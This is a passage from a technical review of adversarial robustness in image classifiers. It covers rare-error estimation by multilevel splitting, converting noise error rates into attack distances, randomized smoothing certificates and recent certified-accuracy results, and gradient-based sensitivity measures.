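Rounding to the nearest recorded step length may explain the rarest failures. The steps were about 0.02 apart, so an image only 0.002 from the boundary would have a recorded attack length of 0.02, ten times too long. Images that close to the boundary are uncommon, but so are failures at twice the attack's length, which occur for only about one or two images in a thousand. The same rounding could explain part of the ImageNet result, which requires the recorded length to be about 11 times too long for 2.5% of the images.

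A side experiment also suggests that the attacks were longer than they needed to be. Sutton and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel value. The average length of a successful attack fell in all nine problems, for example from 1.25 to 0.69 for aeroplanes against cars, even though training with noise should, if anything, push the boundary away from the images. The boundary may have moved closer, but it seems more likely that noise training smoothed the networks, so that the gradient at the clean image pointed more directly at the boundary.

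The other explanation is that the boundary curves slightly towards the image, so long perturbations reach it sooner than they would reach a plane. For perturbations ten times as long as the adversarial distance r, a boundary that curved towards the image in every direction with a radius of about 130r would have the same effect on CIFAR-10 as an attack that found perturbations 1.6 times too long. A radius of about 55r would account for the ImageNet failures.

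But the subspace experiment by Fawzi and colleagues counts against this. Their perturbations were also about ten times as long as r, and on average slightly longer than a flat boundary predicts. If the boundary bent towards the images, they would have been shorter. Fawzi and colleagues tested different networks, so their result is not conclusive. Repeating the noise experiment with an attack designed to minimise distance, such as FAB, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

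If weak attacks are the main cause, the experiment overstates how well noise finds vulnerable images, because the noise was larger relative to the true adversarial distance than the table's labels indicate.

### Counting rare errors by splitting

Evaluators sometimes need the error rate at a noise scale where errors are very rare, for instance because inputs with larger noise would no longer resemble any the model will receive. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *SCARCE* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% by plain sampling takes about ten million draws.

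Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a technique called multilevel splitting to this problem. It replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. In terms of the margin, it works like this:

1. Draw N noisy copies of the image and compute the margin of each.
2. Find the level that a tenth of the margins fall below, and discard the copies above it.
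3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are N copies again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps. Reject any step that would take the margin back above the level, and accept the others with probabilities that preserve the original noise distribution.
5. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the copies have a margin below zero, which makes them errors. Multiply the final share of errors by 0.1 for each earlier round.

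Suppose the cat image has a flat boundary and the noise scale is 0.24. The margin of a noisy copy then averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A tenth of the copies have margins below 1.49, and a tenth of those are below 1.07. Four more rounds give levels of 0.76, 0.51, 0.29 and 0.10. About 29% of the copies below 0.10 are errors, so the estimated error rate after six rounds is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or about 3 in 10 million.

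Splitting requires a forward pass for every small step. With the settings that Webb and colleagues used most, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the cat example takes about 60 million passes. Plain sampling would take about 350 million for 10% accuracy. The advantage grows quickly as errors become rarer, because each tenfold drop in the error rate adds one round to splitting but multiplies the number of passes for plain sampling by ten. For a rate of 10⁻¹², splitting would take roughly 120 million passes and plain sampling roughly 100 trillion.

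Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties, and splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the 8 rarest and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. On image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two methods gave similar estimates wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to measure. CIFAR-10 needed more steps per round than MNIST, which has a quarter as many inputs. With too few steps, the copies stay too similar and the estimate becomes unreliable.

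If no errors exist, splitting would go on forever, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold. They warn that this can hide the errors that matter most to an attacker. In one experiment with a threshold of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, an ordinary MNIST network appeared mostly robust to uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. But if the decision boundary is flat and all 784 pixels have equal weight, the error rate under this noise is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ even when an attacker needs to change each pixel by only 0.05.

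More recent estimators are designed to take fewer steps or choose better levels. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, describes one that uses gradients to guide the random moves. Webb and colleagues had suggested using gradients to speed up splitting, although this requires access to the model's weights.

Wang and colleagues keep the rounds but replace the margin with a learned score. They train a second network to map noisy images to a space where known errors lie apart from correctly classified images, then rank each copy by its closeness to the errors. They tested the method on 100 MNIST images whose average error rate, measured with a million plain draws per image, was 0.403%. Their estimates averaged between 0.402% and 0.403%. A conventional splitting method gave 0.96%, with a mean absolute error 400 to 500 times larger than theirs.

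This comparison is weaker evidence about rare errors than it appears. At a rate of 0.4%, plain sampling needs only about 25,000 draws for 10% relative error, whereas the new method used around 670,000 model queries per run and needed labelled errors to start from. Wang and colleagues attribute the conventional method's overestimate to badly chosen thresholds, so it isn't a flaw of splitting in general. Their statistical guarantee limits only overestimation. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true rate, but there is no limit on underestimation, which is the more dangerous mistake.

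### Estimating the rate without counting

Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by assuming that the boundaries are flat and calculating the error rate directly. Their simpler method, the Taylor estimator, uses the linear formula to calculate the distance r to each rival class's boundary from the margin over that class and the margin's gradient, both taken at the clean image. With only two classes, the error rate is Φ(−r/σ).

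With more classes, adding up the error rates for the separate boundaries would count some noisy copies more than once, because a single perturbation can cross several boundaries. Suppose each of two wrong classes has a 1% chance of scoring higher than the correct one. The total error rate is 1.99% if their boundaries are at right angles and 1% if the boundaries coincide. To correct for this, Han and colleagues compute the angles between the gradients and use them as correlations in a multivariate normal distribution. The result is exact for a linear classifier with any number of classes.

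For a curved boundary, the gradient at the clean image may not describe the region where the noisy copies fall. Han and colleagues' other method, the MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator, therefore averages the margins and gradients over several noisy copies before doing the same calculation. This gives the linear function that best fits the model across the noisy region. They prove that, for quadratic boundaries, the Taylor estimator's error is limited by the greatest curvature in any direction, and the MMSE estimator's by the difference between the greatest and the average curvature, because averaging removes the curvature that is the same in all directions.

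The MMSE estimator stabilizes after about 5 to 10 noisy copies, compared with about 10,000 for plain sampling. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, with the copies processed in batches on a graphics card, plain sampling took 35 seconds, the MMSE estimator 2 seconds and the Taylor estimator less than 1 second. Without batching, they took about 20 minutes, 6 seconds and 2 seconds.

Han and colleagues tested the estimators' accuracy by comparing them with plain sampling, which used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The MMSE estimator, which used 500 copies, came closest to the sampling results, followed closely by the Taylor estimator. The probability the model assigns to its answer, which some evaluators use as a measure of confidence, was the least accurate. Both estimators were more accurate at small noise scales. Training with a penalty on the gradient norm, which makes a model more nearly linear, extended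 the range of scales over which they worked well.

However, the comparison measures errors in the probability that the answer stays the same. At small scales that probability is close to 1 for most images, so an estimator can look accurate even when its estimate of the error rate is badly wrong. If the true error rate is 0.01% and the estimate is 0.1%, the two probabilities differ by only 0.09 percentage points, but the estimated error rate is ten times too high. 10,000 copies also can't provide a reliable reference for rates this low, because even a run with no errors is consistent with a rate of 0.03%.

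Both estimators also require the model's weights, and any defect in its gradients affects their results, whereas gradient masking does not affect a plain count of errors.

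## Converting a noise error rate into an attack distance

An evaluator can use the expression −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) to convert an error rate μ, measured with Gaussian noise of scale σ, into a distance for judging how large an attack the model can withstand. For example, it gives 0.23 when μ = 1% and σ = 0.1. Three results in the literature use this expression or a similar one, but they concern different models and different distances, and only two of them are guarantees.

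### One expression, three claims

The half-space estimate, r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), approximates the distance from the clean image to the measured model's nearest error. It is exact for a flat boundary, as the linear case showed. Without that assumption, the error rate hardly constrains r. Suppose the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. A tiny pocket of errors could lie right beside the image and add almost nothing to μ. At the other extreme, the errors could fill all the space farther than 5.7 from the image, since only 1% of noise vectors are longer than that. The error rate is therefore compatible with any r between 0 and 5.7.

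The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for any model, but it concerns distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. If a share μ of the copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from widening the error region to include every point within a distance t of it. Among all regions that contain a given share of the noise, a half-space gains the least from this widening. A widened half-space contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ) of the copies, which reaches one half at t = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). An error region of any other shape reaches one half at the same distance or sooner.

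In the example, half of the noisy CIFAR-10 images lie within 0.23 of an error, although they are about 5.5 away from the clean image. Ford and colleagues checked how close real models come to this limit by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, running PGD on every copy and taking the median distance to an error. For all five of their classifiers, the medians were already close to the limit, so the noisy images could become much more robust only if the models made fewer errors in noise. For the median distance to exceed 5 at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵.

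None of this limits how robust the clean image can be. If errors surround the clean image at a distance of 5.7, a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error.

Randomized smoothing replaces the model with a new one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and define a smoothed classifier, whose answer is the class that the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise perturbs the input. If the base classifier gives that class with probability p, the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same under every perturbation shorter than

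R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Setting p = 1 − μ gives the same number as before. If the probability q of the runner-up class is known, the radius improves to (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The proof is based on the worst-case base classifier, the one that would lose the vote after the smallest shift. An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all base classifiers that give the top class with probability p at the original image, the worst case has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of votes for that class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the base classifier.

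| | Half-space estimate | Isoperimetric inequality | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The measured model | The measured model | A new classifier that votes over noisy copies |
| Distance | From the clean image to the nearest error | From a typical noisy copy to the nearest error | From the clean image to the nearest change in the vote |
| Assumption about the boundary | Flat | None | None |
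| Meaning of −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) | An estimate that may be too high or too low | An upper bound on the median | A lower bound |

For a linear model with two classes, all three distances are equal, and smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged, but for a neural network the distances can differ greatly. For example, the smoothed classifier can have a certified radius of 0.23 at an input even though the base classifier has an adversarial example only 0.01 away.

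### How well the half-space estimate fits real networks

Ford and colleagues tested the estimate on ordinary and noise-trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on an adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the model got 1% of noisy copies wrong, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. If the boundary were flat, this distance would be 2.33σ. They plotted medians over groups of 50 images, and most of the points fell close to this value.

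The adversarially trained model departed from the line the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicted from its noise tolerance. Adversarial training and noise training both raised the tolerated σ and the distance, but adversarial training raised the distance more and σ less than noise training did. Using the formula to compare the two models would therefore underrate adversarial training. The reason may be that adversarial training works on perturbations much shorter than the noise. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.2 has a length of about 11, so the training could push the boundary away near the image without doing the same where the noise lands.

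The test supports the formula for typical images better than for individual ones, because medians of 50 images hide much of the scatter. Ford and colleagues also limited PGD to distances of at most 1, so the test couldn't check the formula for images with a tolerated σ above 0.43, where it predicts larger distances. Some true distances may also be shorter than the ones PGD found.

An ImageNet example shows how the formula can fail on a single image. At σ = 0.08, the model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of one photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246, and a PGD attack aimed at the same class found an error at 0.189. These distances agree reasonably well, considering that the noise vectors were about 31 long. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the model classified the image as an indri,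 a kind of lemur. If the boundary with that class were flat, the model would have classified about 38% of the noisy copies as indris, and counting all errors would have revealed the closer boundary. If the indri region is small or strongly curved, even counting all errors could have missed it.

### Working from a count

Suppose an evaluator adds noise with σ = 0.25 to a CIFAR-10 image and counts 50 errors in 10,000 draws. The error rate is 0.5%, and since Φ⁻¹(0.005) = −2.58, the half-space estimate is r = 0.64. Sampling error has little effect, because the 95% interval for the rate, 0.37% to 0.66%, corresponds to distances from 0.67 down to 0.62. The number of rival classes matters more. If the errors are spread evenly over nine flat boundaries at equal distances, r could be about 0.82.

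By this estimate, an attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 will fail on the image. For attacks limited in the maximum norm, the estimate rules out success only if each coordinate changes by less than about 3/255, which is r = 0.64 spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates. The usual budget is 8/255.

If the evaluator sees no errors in 10,000 draws, the error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.0003) is −3.43, so under the half-space model r is at least 3.43σ, or 0.86 in this example. The result sets no upper limit on r, because an extremely robust model would also produce no errors.

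This conversion goes most seriously wrong when a pocket of errors near the image contains fewer than one noisy copy in several thousand. The count would still be zero, and the true r could be far below 0.86. Training on noise of a similar scale can also make the estimate too high, since it reduces the error rate more than it moves the boundary. Clipping pixel values can do the same because it shortens the noise. Errors that occur only far from the image make the estimate too low, as with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. A more extreme example is an adversarially trained MNIST model that does worse in noise than an ordinary one.

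A quick check is to repeat the count at another noise scale. If the boundary is flat and the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, it should be about 12% at σ = 0.2. A rate of 30% would imply that r is 0.10 instead of 0.23, and the evaluator should then trust neither figure. Agreement between the two scales supports the estimate but doesn't prove it, because noise may miss a small pocket of errors at both scales.

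### Are noise errors and adversarial examples one phenomenon?

Ford and colleagues argue that, given how often models fail in noise, adversarial examples lie about as close to clean images as a linear model would predict, so an oddly shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them. They drew two-dimensional slices through a clean image, an error from noise and an error from PGD. In some slices, the two errors lay in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. Other slices were less regular, including one where the two errors belonged to different classes. They also note that training against one kind of error reduces the other, and that several failed defences against attacks did not improve robustness to noise either.

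Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, obtained a contrasting result on artificial data. Their classifier has to decide whether a curve in an image crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of numbers and works out the correct label, so they could train on 66 million images and estimate how far each one is from the true boundary between the classes. The network reached 98.75% accuracy. About 53% of its test errors were within the smallest distance they tried of the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary images, so most of the mistakes were on hard cases. However, a PGD attack on the pixels with a Euclidean budget of 0.15 cut accuracy to 12.86%, and it worked on easy images as well as hard ones.

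Attacks did much less damage when they changed the numbers that define the curve instead of the pixels. Every altered image was still one the program could have drawn, and accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Kindermans and Staats conclude that most adversarial examples succeed because they fall outside the set of images that the training data covers.

To test this explanation, Kindermans and Staats augmented the training data with Gaussian noise of scale 0.08. The noise vectors were about 4.8 long, 32 times the attack budget. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining adversarial errors, like the test errors, were mostly close to the true boundary. PGD still did far more damage than random noise of equal length, which they partly attribute to the isoperimetric inequality.

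The two papers' findings conflict less than they seem to. Kindermans and Staats show that adversarial errors differ from errors on clean test images, and Ford and colleagues link adversarial errors to errors on noisy images. The large effect of training on noisy images supports that link. Under the half-space model, a network can withstand a perturbation of 0.15 on a given input only if its error rate is below 3% when noise with σ = 0.08 is added to that input. A network trained on 66 million images may achieve this for most inputs.

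Natural images are harder. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of scale 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images, and its resistance to attack improved only moderately. Kindermans and Staats expect their result to weaken as images get larger. When they doubled the width and height of the curve images, and doubled the attack budget to keep the change per pixel the same, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack was 88.52%. The evidence supports a close connection between noise errors and adversarial examples, but not one close enough to give a reliable attack distance for every image.

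### Computing a smoothing certificate

Smoothing avoids the assumption about the boundary, but the evaluator can only estimate the probability p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run the base classifier on each, and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how many receive the candidate class.
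3. Calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the candidate class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step uses new copies because the first sample would be biased in favour of the class that happened to win it. If σ is 0.25 and the classifier assigns the candidate class to 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower limit for p is 98.9% and the certified radius is 0.57. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius within which the vote can change.

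The certificate applies only if the user deploys the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote for every prediction. Voting needs fewer noisy copies than certification does. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. The base classifier also has to recognise objects in heavy noise, which ordinary networks do poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0. The smoothed classifier's certificate is therefore little help in judging how vulnerable an existing model is.

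### The sampling cost

Certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a graphics card from that time. Sutton and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, that their warning about exponentially many samples also applies to methods that certify robustness with random noise.

The warning doesn't apply to smoothing, which fixes σ instead of the length of the noise. A certificate also doesn't depend on finding an error. If the classifier assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, the certified radius is 3.8σ in any dimension.

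Certification requires more noisy copies as the radius grows relative to σ. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, certification at 99.9% confidence takes about 300 copies for a radius of 2σ, 5,100 for 3σ, 220,000 for 4σ and 24 million for 5σ. Raising σ reduces the number of copies needed for a given radius but makes the images harder to recognise. This is less of a problem for large images, which stay recognisable at noise levels that would ruin a small version of the same picture.

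Sutton and colleagues' argument does apply if the noise has to be short. On a 224 by 224 photograph, noise of length 1 has a σ of 0.0026, and even if the classifier gave 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the certified radius would be only 0.01.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy has risen considerably since 2019, mainly because researchers found better base classifiers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) removed noise from images with a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, before passing them to an ordinary classifier. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, without any further training.

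The denoiser's mistakes still cause the classifier to make errors. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that made those mistakes especially harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They certified 74% of 100 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, compared with 68% in their own tests of an earlier method that trained the classifier on randomly chosen denoised images. With so few photographs, each figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

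Methods that avoid sampling have also improved, but they still certify fewer images. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces networks of up to two billion parameters with a proven limit on how fast their outputs can change. Dividing the margin by that limit gives a radius that holds with certainty and takes only one forward pass to compute.

| ImageNet method | Copies per certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
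|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | | 71% | | |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues | No sampling | | 22.4% | |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, had already certified more than 70% by using a diffusion model as the classifier.

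Part of the remaining loss comes from using the same noise scale for every image. A larger σ allows a larger certified radius but makes images harder to recognise, so the classifier makes more mistakes. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed model to choose σ for each image. They also certify this choice, since an attacker might try to change it, and report the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, this gave relative improvements in certified accuracy of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75 over earlier methods with adjustable noise. The method requires about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

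Other researchers have focused on speed. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based methods but certifies fewer ImageNet photographs. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a proxy that is faster to compute, such as a threshold on the model's confidence. They use a sample of clean images to set the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though an attacker has changed the prediction.

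At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, 56% of photographs passed the proxy test, which used one forward pass per photograph, plus 50 to choose the label. Ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 passes. The 5% limit is an average over inputs, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that a particular photograph is safe.

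## Measuring sensitivity with gradients

Counting a model's errors on noisy inputs requires only its outputs. An evaluator who also has the weights can compute the gradient at an input and use it to predict the model's response to any small perturbation. This takes about as much compute as running the model on a few noisy copies of the input. The prediction treats the model as linear over the distance an attack covers, so it is less accurate when the gradient changes quickly over that distance.

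### The predicted rise in loss

The dual norm of the loss gradient is the largest rise in loss, to first order, that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. An attacker with budget ε can therefore raise the loss by about ε times the dual norm. Under a Euclidean budget, the dual norm is the gradient's ordinary length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that if the budget instead limits the change to each pixel, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the derivatives' magnitudes, because the best attack moves every pixel in whichever direction raises the loss.

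Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared this prediction with the actual increase in loss under PGD, using CIFAR-10 test images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels. The two rose and fell together throughout training. But the prediction was only about half the actual increase, because the gradients at the original images were on average half as large as those between each image and its adversarial version. The perturbation limit was 0.08% of the pixel range, about 1/39 of the usual 8/255, and the linear prediction may be less accurate for larger perturbations.

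They also tested the formula indirectly. If a network trains on clean and attacked images in equal parts, its average loss is the clean loss plus half the predicted rise, which is ε/2 times the dual norm of the gradient. Adversarial training should therefore have the same effect as penalizing that norm. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, networks trained in these two ways had nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability at matching strengths. This held even when the training attacks came from PGD, which doesn't rely on a single gradient.

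### From a gradient to a distance

A rise in the loss does not always change the prediction, so estimates of adversarial distance use the margin. For a linear classifier, this distance is r = g(x)/‖w‖, where g(x) is the margin and w is the weight vector. For a network, the gradient of the margin at the input replaces w. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives this estimate for Euclidean distance by replacing the curved boundary with a tangent plane. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) extends it to other norms by dividing by the dual norm of the gradient.

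For example, a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, might give a two-pixel image a cat score of 5.0 and a dog score of 3.0, so the margin is 2.0. The cat score has derivatives of 4 and 1 with respect to the two pixels, and the dog score has derivatives of 1 and −3. The margin's derivatives are the differences, 3 and 4, so its gradient has a Euclidean norm of 5 and an ℓ1 norm of 7.

The estimated Euclidean distance is 2.0/5 = 0.40. The attacker moves this distance by lowering the first pixel by 0.24 and the second by 0.32. If the budget instead limits the change to each pixel, the estimate is 2.0/7, or about 0.29. If the dog score also had derivatives of 4 and 1, both scores would change by the same amount to first order, so no perturbation would change the answer to that order.

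With more classes, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each alternative class and takes the smallest distance, because the nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, the boundary for a third class with a margin of 3.0 and a gradient norm of 10 would be only 0.30 away.

The same calculation is the first step of DeepFool, an attack that moves to the predicted boundary, recomputes the gradients there and repeats until the answer changes. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeepFool took fewer than four steps for most of the 16,500 ImageNet photographs tested, so the first estimate usually needed only a few corrections.

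The gradient at one point cannot guarantee a minimum distance to an adversarial example. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, Hein and Andriushchenko proved in 2017 that dividing the margin by the largest gradient norm within the budget gives a lower bound on that distance. CLEVER estimates that maximum by sampling. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) uses the gradient at the input but adds a bound on the error of the linear prediction. An attack of size ε must fail if ε times the gradient's dual norm, plus the largest possible error within ε, is less than the rise in loss needed for a mistake. This error can be large if the loss curves sharply nearby, so a small gradient alone is not enough for a guarantee.

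Gradients change direction much faster in some models than in others. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradients at very slightly perturbed copies. The average cosine was 0.98 to 1.00 for robust models, 0.85 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.64 (an angle of about 50 degrees) for an ordinary ImageNet network. A single gradient therefore describes a robust model's behavior near an image much better than an ordinary model's.

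### Why the gradient norm alone misleads

The gradient norm, like the margin, depends on the scale of the scores, but the adversarial distance does not. The table shows the effect of multiplying both scores by a constant in the two-pixel example.

| Scores multiplied by | Margin | Gradient norm of the margin | Gradient norm of the loss | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
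| 1 | 2.0 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 0.0000001 | 0.40 |

The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. Its gradient norm is the margin's gradient norm multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. That probability is 12% for the original scores and about 2 in a billion after the scores are multiplied by ten. The last model in the table therefore looks the most vulnerable of the three by the gradient norm of the margin and the safest by that of the loss, although an attacker needs the same perturbation for all three. Dividing the margin by its gradient norm cancels the constant that multiplies the scores.

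Maheshwari and colleagues correct for scale in another way. They divide the change in the scores by the length of the score vector, divide the size of the perturbation by the length of the image, and take the ratio of the first result to the second. This ratio resembles the condition number, which numerical analysts use to describe how strongly a calculation amplifies errors. It averaged about 100 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19, two ImageNet networks, under DeepFool's perturbations. At a ratio of 100, a perturbation with a thousandth of the image's length changes the score vector by a tenth of its length.

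This ratio stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by ten, but it doesn't account for the margin. Adding 100 to both scores in the two-pixel example doesn't change the answers or probabilities, but it makes the score vector 25 times longer and the ratio 25 times smaller.

### What random noise measures

An evaluator can also measure steepness without gradients, by adding small Gaussian noise and recording how far the scores move. If the model is linear at that scale, each score changes by a random amount whose variance is σ² times the squared length of that score's gradient. Adding up the scores gives

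mean squared output change = σ²·‖J‖²_F,

where J is the Jacobian and ‖J‖_F, its Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses this relation to study models that predict the effects of actions. It estimates the Frobenius norm both from small noisy perturbations and from derivatives along random directions, and both estimates were lower for models trained with noise.

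The worst case depends on the largest singular value of the Jacobian, ‖J‖₂. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows that a perturbation of length ε changes the outputs by a squared distance of at most ε²·‖J‖₂², plus terms that are negligible for small ε.

For a single margin, the Jacobian has only one row, the margin's gradient, so both norms equal the gradient's Euclidean length. As in the linear case, noise of scale σ produces changes in the margin whose standard deviation is σ times the gradient norm. Two hundred noisy copies are enough to estimate the gradient norm with a standard error of about 5%. Dividing the margin by this norm gives the same estimated distance as a backward pass.

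The noise can be much smaller than the distance to the boundary, because the evaluator measures changes in the margin and doesn't need the noise to cause errors. This avoids the main drawback of counting errors, but it requires access to the scores or probabilities. Probabilities are enough because the margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities.

For several outputs, the norms satisfy

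‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √(rank of J)·‖J‖₂.

The rank is the number of independent directions in which the outputs can move, and it is at most the number of classes. The Frobenius norm can therefore exceed the largest singular value by a factor of up to 3.2 for ten classes and 32 for a thousand. In the two-pixel example, the Frobenius norm is √27 ≈ 5.20 and the largest singular value is 4.14.

The gap between random and worst-case perturbations is much wider, as in the linear case. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten scores, the worst perturbation moves the scores 17.5 to 55 times as far as typical noise of the same length. An evaluator knows the number of pixels and can use it to correct for most of this gap, which leaves only the uncertainty of a factor of up to 3.2.

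Even an exact largest singular value may not describe the best attack. In the two-pixel example, the direction that moves the scores most is almost entirely a change to the first pixel. Moving in that direction changes the margin by 3.53 per unit of length, compared with 5 along the margin's gradient, so an attacker who followed it would need a perturbation of 0.57 instead of 0.40.

Another norm of the Jacobian, the two-to-infinity norm, is the length of its longest row, which limits how far any single score can move under a Euclidean perturbation. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) estimate this norm by multiplying random vectors of +1s and −1s by the Jacobian's transpose and then by the Jacobian, and using the results to find the longest row. They also show that an earlier variant of the power method for this norm can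 fail on a simple two-row matrix, where it settles on 1 instead of the correct value of 2 with a probability of at least 29.5%.

### What random noise leaves out

The average output change under noise shows how steep the margin is but not in which direction. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies seven sensitive directions for a network with 784 inputs. Removing the part of each adversarial perturbation along these directions eliminated about two thirds of the adversarial effect. Removing the part along seven random directions changed almost nothing, as expected, since such directions contain on average only 0.9% of a perturbation's squared length.

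Gaussian noise also doesn't measure the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which determines the distance when the budget limits the change per pixel. The spread of the margin under noise depends only on the gradient's Euclidean length. For the CIFAR-10 cat from the earlier sections, with a gradient norm of 1.66 spread evenly over all the pixel values, an attacker has to change each value by 5.5/255. If the same gradient norm came from a single pixel value, that value would have to change by 1.20, which is more than the pixel range. The spread under noise is the same in both cases, even though the distances differ by a factor of 55.

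Uniform noise with a limit per pixel doesn't solve this problem, because it affects the margin much as Gaussian noise does. Cauchy noise would work in principle, because the median size of the margin's change would be proportional to the ℓ1 norm. But in a CIFAR-10 image, the largest coordinate of such noise would typically be about 2,000 times the median one in absolute value, so the model would have to be linear over a very wide range of perturbation sizes.

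The Euclidean norm may be a good substitute for the ℓ1 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture with several methods and found that the average ℓ1 and Euclidean gradient norms were almost perfectly proportional. The ratio didn't depend on the training method, but it changed with image size, and not simply in proportion to √d, so an evaluator would have to calibrate it separately for each size. The comparison used averages over many images, which may hide differences between individual ones.

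### Gradients and image size

The Euclidean and ℓ1 norms scale differently with image size. For a unit that computes a weighted sum of d inputs, developers usually choose random initial weights with a variance proportional to 1/d, so that the output stays about the same size whatever d is. Each weight then has a magnitude of about 1/√d. The Euclidean norm of the weights stays constant, but their ℓ1 norm, the sum of their magnitudes, grows as d × 1/√d = √d.

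Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth occurs in deep networks at initialisation. The proof assumes ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, and makes the following assumptions:

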